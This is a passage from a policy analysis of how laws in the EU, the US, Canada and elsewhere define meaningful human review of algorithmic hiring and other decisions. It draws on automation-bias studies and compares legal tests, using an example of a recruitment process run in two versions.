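Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much heavier reliance on AI advice when 528 people screened CVs. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw five candidates for each job: two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored about 90% of the time. Some people's choices shifted even though they thought the advice was poor.

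The gap between 55% and 90% may come from the choices the reviewers faced. The applicants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals reasons to disagree with the software. When several candidates look equally suitable, a recommendation can determine the choice without the reviewer ignoring any evidence. Such cases are common near a hiring cut-off, and they are also where a reviewer would find it hardest to show afterwards that the software had made the difference.

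### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers should stop treating human review as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws in them.

Policies that call for meaningful human review expect officials to understand the algorithm, overrule it when it is wrong and avoid relying on it too much. Green found little evidence that people do these things reliably, and pointed out that an official who overrules an algorithm may be replacing a good recommendation with a bad one.

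The second flaw follows from the first. If the public believes that an official will catch mistakes, an agency can introduce a tool that is unreliable or unsuitable for the decision. When the tool fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green also objects to the earlier decision to adopt the tool.

Green would move the check to before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it for the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight would work. The public would then have a democratic say before the agency could go ahead.

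The end of the Polish system fits this proposal quite well. Counsellors had the final say for five years, but they didn't stop the program from disadvantaging people. AlgorithmWatch reports that the state audit office found the program ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and that the constitutional court objected to the way the government had authorised its use of data. The government then scrapped it. So it was institutions outside the job centres that brought the program to an end, though the court's objection was mostly procedural.

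Green's first claim is easier to dispute. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which officials work. In the Polish job centres, policy, organisation, professional norms and the software itself all affected how counsellors oversaw it. An employer can't remove the limits of human thinking, but it can remove a warning message or cut a caseload. If this argument is right, the evidence shows that certain jobs make good review nearly impossible, which is a weaker conclusion than Green's.

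But Green responds persuasively that organisations usually buy this software to save staff time, so they have little reason to pay for the conditions that reviewers need.

### Where reviewers helped

The best evidence against Green comes from a workplace where reviewers had those conditions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023 a program has offered them 100 suggestions before they start searching, but they can skip the list.

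The researchers compared 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Their measure, which works like New York City's impact ratio, is the rate at which women were selected divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal treatment.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The program alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the program's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
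| – their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| – their choices from their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters chose a fairer set from the list than the program's own top suggestions, and an even fairer one when they looked beyond the list. The recruiter in version A of the hiring example can't look beyond the list, because the software has already removed 900 applicants. The firm could copy Jobindex by letting the recruiter search the rejected applications.

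Jobindex's recruiters may also have done better than Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals because the company hides candidates' names, photos and gender. This gives a recruiter less opportunity to act on a preference for men or women.

Kaya and Bogers couldn't assign vacancies at random. Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the vacancies. The ratio also measures equality between men and women, not whether the recruiters found the best people, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

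In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two made different mistakes. The result may not carry over from written cases to a busy ward.

Mistakes are easier to find when a person and a program judge each case separately. Suppose a doctor and a program each diagnose 80 patients in 100 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right about 64 patients and both wrong about four. In the other 32 cases, one is right and the other wrong. A second doctor who examines those 32 cases will see 16 of the program's 20 mistakes. But if the first doctor sees the program's answer beforehand and adopts it, there are no disagreements to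 show which cases the second doctor should examine.

This is the reason to have reviewers record their own judgement first, as in version B, even though it takes time. Green also considers this a promising remedy.

Better software may make reviewers less careful, an effect Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua's recruitment experiment, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

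### Which legal criteria the evidence supports

**Authority.** Nearly every definition of meaningful review requires that the reviewer be able to change the result. A reviewer without that power can't correct anything, but having it was not enough for the Polish counsellors or the professionals in the Commission's experiment.

The evidence supports competence more strongly than the other criteria, but not in the form that laws use. Colorado requires training, and the AI Act requires competence and training. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it mattered whether people were better than the software at the same task, while the type of participant made no significant difference. A firm could satisfy the law with a well-trained recruiter who is less accurate than the software.

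Colorado and California expect reviewers to understand the software's output, and the FDA's exemption relies on doctors being able to examine the basis for a recommendation. In the pooled experiments, giving people an explanation or the software's level of confidence had no significant effect on how well people and software performed together. Some explanations could still help, such as a guideline that a doctor can look up, but the average result is a poor basis for assuming that disclosure leads reviewers to correct the software.

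Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues warned their participants about discrimination, but it still affected the participants' choices. The experiment had no comparable group without a warning, so it doesn't show whether the warning reduced the effect.

Most of the legal definitions leave out how much time reviewers have, although the evidence suggests it matters. Among recruiters at Jobindex who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 for the CVs they looked at and 0.81 for the people they then contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention explains the improvement. The recruiters weren't randomly given more or less time, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

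Under several laws, reviewers should consider all the relevant data. Jobindex's recruiters could find candidates whom the program hadn't suggested, and the doctors in the diagnosis study made different mistakes from the models. Both results suggest that reviewers are more useful when they can contribute something the software lacks. A reviewer who only rereads the data the software has already used may satisfy the legal wording without adding much.

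The largest gap in the research concerns the supervisor who watches a system and can stop it, whom Baum and Laux call a switch. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's advice. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of oversight that Article 14 requires.

An organisation could test its own reviewers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who decide alone with people who see the software's prediction, with and without supporting evidence, and checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups of applicants. A cheaper test would be to plant 50 wrong scores among 1,000 applications and count how many the recruiter catches. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends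 giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The definitions of meaningful review in Colorado, California and Britain don't require such tests, so a firm can meet them without knowing whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

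## What the legal tests share, how they differ, and how drafters have closed the gaps

Whether reviewers catch mistakes affects a firm's duties only if the law gives weight to their work. The table compares the eight cases on this point, with two rows for any case that contains two tests. A dash means the recruitment example doesn't apply.

| Case | Where the person counts | Words of the test | Who judges first | Version A | Version B |
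|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU definition of an AI system | Definition | "varying levels of autonomy" | Provider | AI system | AI system |
| 2. EU AI Act, high-risk class | Hardly at all in the classification, then as a duty of oversight | "materially influence" | Provider | High-risk | High-risk |
| 3. GDPR, Article 22 | Trigger | "based solely on automated processing" | The organisation that decides | Applies to the 900 | Should not apply |
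| 4. US agencies' use of AI | Risk class | "a principal basis" | The agency | High-impact | Depends on how many results the score changed |
| US autonomous weapons | Risk class | "select and engage" | Defense Department | – | – |
| 5. New York City hiring law | Definition | "substantially assist or replace" | Employer | Covered, unless equal weights defeat the test | Probably not covered |
| 6. Colorado | Definition | "materially influence" | Company, with a draft presumption against it | Covered for the 900 | Covered only where the score changed the result |
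| California privacy rules | Definition | "substantially replace" | Business | Covered for the 900 | Not covered |
| 7. US clinical software | Definition of a medical device | A professional can independently review the basis | Maker | – | – |
| California health insurers | Duty | Only a licensed professional may deny care | Insurer | – | – |
| 8. California automated vehicles | Definition | "active physical control or monitoring" | Maker, though the DMV can disagree | – | – |

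In nearly every row, the party that would have to carry out the duties is also the first to judge whether they apply.

Versions A and B get the same result in two of the seven rows on hiring, the EU's definition and its high-risk class. Both depend on how the software works and what it is for, which a recruiter doesn't change. The other five tests depend on how much the software influences the result, so they can favour a firm that reads every application over one that reads a tenth of them. But a firm may be able to pass such a test by exaggerating what its recruiter does, which would not help it under the AI Act's classification.

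Similar words can also have different effects. In the AI Act, "materially influence" is part of a filter that can't exempt software that profiles people. Version B therefore stays high-risk even if its score has almost no effect. In Colorado the same phrase sets the threshold for the whole act, so version B falls outside the act for most applicants.

### Five gaps that recur

1. **"Solely" wording.** If a duty applies only when no person takes part, a firm can try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". European courts and authorities interpret the GDPR more strictly than that, but Nebraska's law on health insurers invites the same argument.
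2. **Weights that the user sets.** A New York employer decides for itself whether a score outweighs its other criteria, and a US agency decides whether a score is a principal basis for its decisions. Neither has to convince an outsider first.
3. **One system in several parts.** The AI Act counters this by assessing connected programs together, but New York's rules are less clear. Suppose an employer uses three programs to score skills, experience and education, and gives each score a third of the weight. Software would decide every result although no score outweighed another. The city could reply that the three are one tool.
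4. **Stated intent.** The class of a drone, a driver-assistance feature or a program for doctors depends partly on what its maker or user intends people to do with it. An instruction to supervise costs almost nothing to write.
5. **Filtering before the person looks.** The recruiter in version A could be extremely careful with 100 applications and still have no influence on the other 900.

The word "solely" is much easier to enforce when no person took part in the decision, as a case against Uber shows. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and had deactivated accounts both temporarily and permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority classed these as automated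 decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger, and that Uber will appeal.

Uber had told the Dutch courts that two specialists had to agree on permanent closures for fraud, but CNIL's summary doesn't mention those closures. The fine therefore gives little guidance on how much review is enough. It gives other companies a strong reason to add some kind of reviewer, so the next disputes are likely to be about the quality of the review.

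### Covering software that assists

The simplest way to close the "solely" gap is to cover software that helps people make decisions as well as software that makes them. Canada has done this for its federal government since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

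Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making originally covered systems used "to recommend or make" a decision, so one could argue that it excluded a program that only produced a score. In 2022, the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* listed the wording of the scope as needing clarification and noted that the directive left out decisions about federal employees. Since 2023 the directive has covered any tool used to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client".

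The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the Directive covers cases where an officer makes the final decision. A system is covered if it gives the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file at any point in the process. This also closes much of the filtering gap, because an early automated step counts even if a person decides later.

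Under the directive, a department's duties depend on how much harm the decision could do, on a scale from Level I to Level IV. The department must publish an impact assessment at every level. In the 2023 text, software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The person's involvement doesn't exempt the department from its other duties, such as outside expert review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records further amendments in June 2025, which it describes as strengthening transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

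If the firm in the recruitment example were a Canadian department, the directive would cover both versions, because the guide lists AI tools that screen résumés and pass the best candidates to the interview stage. If the impact assessment put the software at Level III, version A would break the directive because no person decided on the 900 rejections. Version B would comply. The quality of the process therefore affects whether it is lawful, but not whether the directive applies.

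The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or private firms. It generally exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly changes them. The 2023 text doesn't specify how carefully the person must make the final decision, so a department could still have an official rubber-stamp decisions at Level III, though this wouldn't relieve the department of its other duties.

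#### The Platform Work Directive

The EU took a similar approach for the roughly 43 million people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which each member state must write into its own law, covers software that "helps assign work or make decisions about workers", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must tell workers about these systems, let them contest decisions that affect their working conditions and give them access to human review of significant ones.

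*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that only a person may suspend or dismiss a worker. It supports this rule with a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and can't show how many mistakes a human decision-maker would have made.

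A platform could still have an employee click "suspend" on every case the software flags. But the worker's rights to information and review apply whether software makes a decision or only supports it, so the click would gain the platform less than under a law that covers only fully automated decisions.

The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers. If the firm in the example were a delivery platform that used the same process to decide which couriers to suspend, version A would be unlawful for every courier whom the software suspended by itself. Version B would meet the rule that a person must decide. The platform would owe its couriers information and review in both versions.

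Most workers don't have these rights in national law yet. The day after the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four of the 27 member states had missed it. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published a work plan, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. The Court of Justice can fine states for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers.

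### Dropping the technology test

Canada's directive covers simple rules and regression as well as AI, but it applies only to technology. A broader US rule implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online text of the rule, defines a patient care decision support tool as "any automated or non-automated tool" or method used to support clinical decisions.

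The definition covers tools on paper. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's commentary, gives the example of a flowchart for triage (sorting patients by urgency). A hospital can't avoid the rule by replacing a neural network with a points table, or by showing that a doctor makes the final decision. Software that is exempt from FDA regulation because doctors can check its advice can still fall under it.

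Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money must not discriminate through the use of these tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

The duty to search is narrower than the ban. The hospital would not have to identify a program that uses postcodes instead of race, even though postcodes can reveal much the same thing, but it could still break the ban by using that program. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* adds that many tools used in health care are outside the definition. Billing software, for example, doesn't support clinical decisions.

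The rule remains in force, but how far the government will enforce it is uncertain. A federal court struck out its provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rest. But in July, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI.

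Section 1557 borrows part of its ban from Title VI, so the July change could weaken the health rule in cases where a tool unintentionally disadvantages patients of one race. HHS didn't mention the rule on decision tools in its announcement. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but intent is much harder to prove.

A hiring law written this way would cover versions A and B, and also a recruiter who used no software. For example, a recruiter who subtracted five points on a paper form for every gap in an applicant's employment could disadvantage women who had taken time off to raise children. US employment discrimination law already works like this, so the applicants suing Workday don't have to prove that its software is AI. But a law covering every method can't easily include duties designed for software, such as testing a model before release.

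### Defining review by conditions an auditor can check

Laws that give firms credit for human review usually require the reviewer to have authority and understand the software. An auditor can confirm both from a job description and a training certificate without learning whether any review took place. Drafters could instead choose conditions that leave evidence in the process itself. The table applies four such conditions to the recruitment example, where each version rejects 960 people.

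| Condition | What an auditor would check | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer saw the case | Rejected applicants whose application someone opened | 60 of 960 | 960 of 960 |
| The reviewer had time | Median time per rejected applicant | Zero | About five minutes |
| The reviewer formed an independent view | Grades recorded before the score appeared | None | 1,000 |
| The reviewer catches mistakes | Planted errors found, if each one puts a good applicant below the cut-off | None | Unknown until the firm runs the test |

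Some existing rules contain pieces of this. The FDA considers whether doctors have time to review advice, and Canada's 2023 text requires a way to verify that staff have completed their training at Level IV. Colorado's proposed Standard 1 accepted as evidence a judgement recorded before the output appeared, but the state moved to a looser standard.

Firms could satisfy some of these conditions without reviewing anything. For example, a recruiter can leave each application open for five minutes while doing something else. A check that uses planted errors is harder to pass without reviewing because the recruiter doesn't know where the errors are. A firm could plant them in invented applications, so that no real applicant suffers from a deliberately wrong score.

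### Logging disagreements and shifting the burden of proof

Several of these conditions depend on records. The obvious figure to record is how often reviewers overrule the software, but the evidence from job centres and experiments shows that it is hard to interpret. A second figure helps:

- override rate = results the reviewer changed ÷ all cases
- deference rate = disagreements settled in the software's favour ÷ all disagreements

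Suppose two recruiters, Anna and Ben, each handle 1,000 applications and overrule the software five times. Their override rate is 0.5%, close to the 0.58% in the Polish job centres. Anna's grades conflicted with the software's scores only five times, and she kept her own view each time, so her deference rate is zero. Ben's grades conflicted with the scores 200 times, and he gave way 195 times, so his deference rate is 97.5%. Their override rates are the same because Anna rarely disagreed with the software and Ben usually gave way when he did.

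A high deference rate shows that the software determined the outcome in most of the disputed cases, which is what the tests of influence are meant to detect. It doesn't prove that Ben was wrong to defer, because the software may have been better. A firm can calculate the rate for version B, where the recruiter grades each application first, but not for version A, which has no earlier grade to compare with the score.

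The missing record matters more if the firm has the burden of proof. Colorado's draft rules would presume that a score influenced a decision when the two match, and the Amsterdam appeal court held Uber's lack of evidence about its reviewers against it. The Platform Work Directive uses the same technique for employment status. It presumes that people whose work a platform controls are employees unless the company proves otherwise.

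A firm has to prove its case only if someone challenges it, and applicants can't challenge software they don't know about. In New York, an employer that decides its recruiters' judgment outweighs the software's score doesn't have to notify anyone. Putting the burden of proof on employers there would therefore achieve little unless they also had to notify applicants even when a person makes the decision. The Canadian directive requires such notice from Level II upwards, whether software makes the decision wholly or in part.

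### Judging the person and the software as one system

All these changes treat the person as a safeguard and try to make that safeguard effective. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price question whether the person should be treated as a safeguard in the first place. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person because people are supposed to be good at what the software does badly. This ignores the new problems that arise when people and software work together, such as automation bias or a handover that comes too late.

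Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate the combined system of person and machine. Lawmakers would first decide the person's role, such as correcting errors or answering for the result, and then require the conditions that role needs. The proposal draws on human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. California's new rules for driverless cars partly resemble this approach, because a company's safety case must cover its remote assistants as well as the car.

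For hiring, a regulator could test the results of the whole process. In version A, the firm could ask experienced recruiters to read a random 100 of the 900 rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they would have invited three of those applicants, the best estimate is that the process wrongly rejected about 27 people. Reading the sample would take a little over eight hours, compared with more than 80 for every application. The estimate would be rough, because three in 100 is statistically consistent with anything from about 6 to 77 wrongly rejected applicants.

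Version B would have to pass a similar test, and it might not do better. If the software is more accurate than the recruiter, the recruiter may reject good applicants whom the software scored highly. Most other tests favour version B because a person reads everything, but a test of the whole system would show whether the person's reading improved the result.

Testing the whole system has two serious limits. It requires some agreement on the right answer, which is easier to reach when a car hits a barrier than when a recruiter chooses between two applicants. Good average results also don't help a person whom the process wrongly rejected, who still needs an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. Testing can therefore replace rules about which steps people and machines perform, but not rights of appeal.

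### Objections to the wider rules

Businesses object that a law covering assistance would cover spreadsheets. The concern is reasonable because almost any office program assists someone. Canada's directive addresses it by excluding systems that "automate calculations" or apply straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. It still covers systems that apply rules officials based on their own experience and judgement. If a department put its own points system for grants in a spreadsheet, the directive would probably apply, and it probably should, because the points would influence who got the money.

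The Canadian answer is incomplete because the guide also covers software that only presents information from several sources to an officer, which describes many government databases. Scaling the duties helps. At Level I, the 2023 text requires an impact assessment and a general explanation of common decisions, but no expert review or notice to clients.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. California's privacy agency expected the first-year cost of its rules to fall by more than 80% once they no longer covered software that only facilitates decisions. Sampling and automatic logs cost little per applicant, but an impact assessment may cost a firm with 50 applicants nearly as much as it costs a firm with 50,000. Small firms therefore have a stronger case for exemptions, though their applicants can be harmed just as badly.

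A third objection is that firms will have less reason to pay for real review if it doesn't reduce their legal duties. Under the AI Act, for example, the firm in version B spends more than 80 hours reading applications but has the same duties as the firm in version A. Good review still makes it easier to show adequate oversight, and the records can help in a discrimination case. But these incentives may not persuade a firm that expects neither an inspection nor a lawsuit.

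How far relief would help depends on the firm's size. Suppose the legal duties take 120 hours of staff time a year, however many applications the firm receives. Reading an application takes five minutes, and approving the software's output without reading takes nine seconds.

| Applications a year | Hours for the duties | Hours to read everything | Hours to click "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 83 | 2.5 |
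| 10,000 | 120 | 833 | 25 |

If the law gives relief for any human involvement, both firms will click. If it gives relief only for review that an auditor can verify, the smaller firm saves time by reading every application, but the larger firm will accept the duties and keep version A. If it gives no relief, both firms have the duties and no financial reason to read more. The objection is a good argument for offering audited relief to smaller employers, as long as applicants still receive notice. For large employers, the cost of reading grows with every application, while the duties cost roughly the same however many there are, so a legislature that wants people to read more of them would have to require it.
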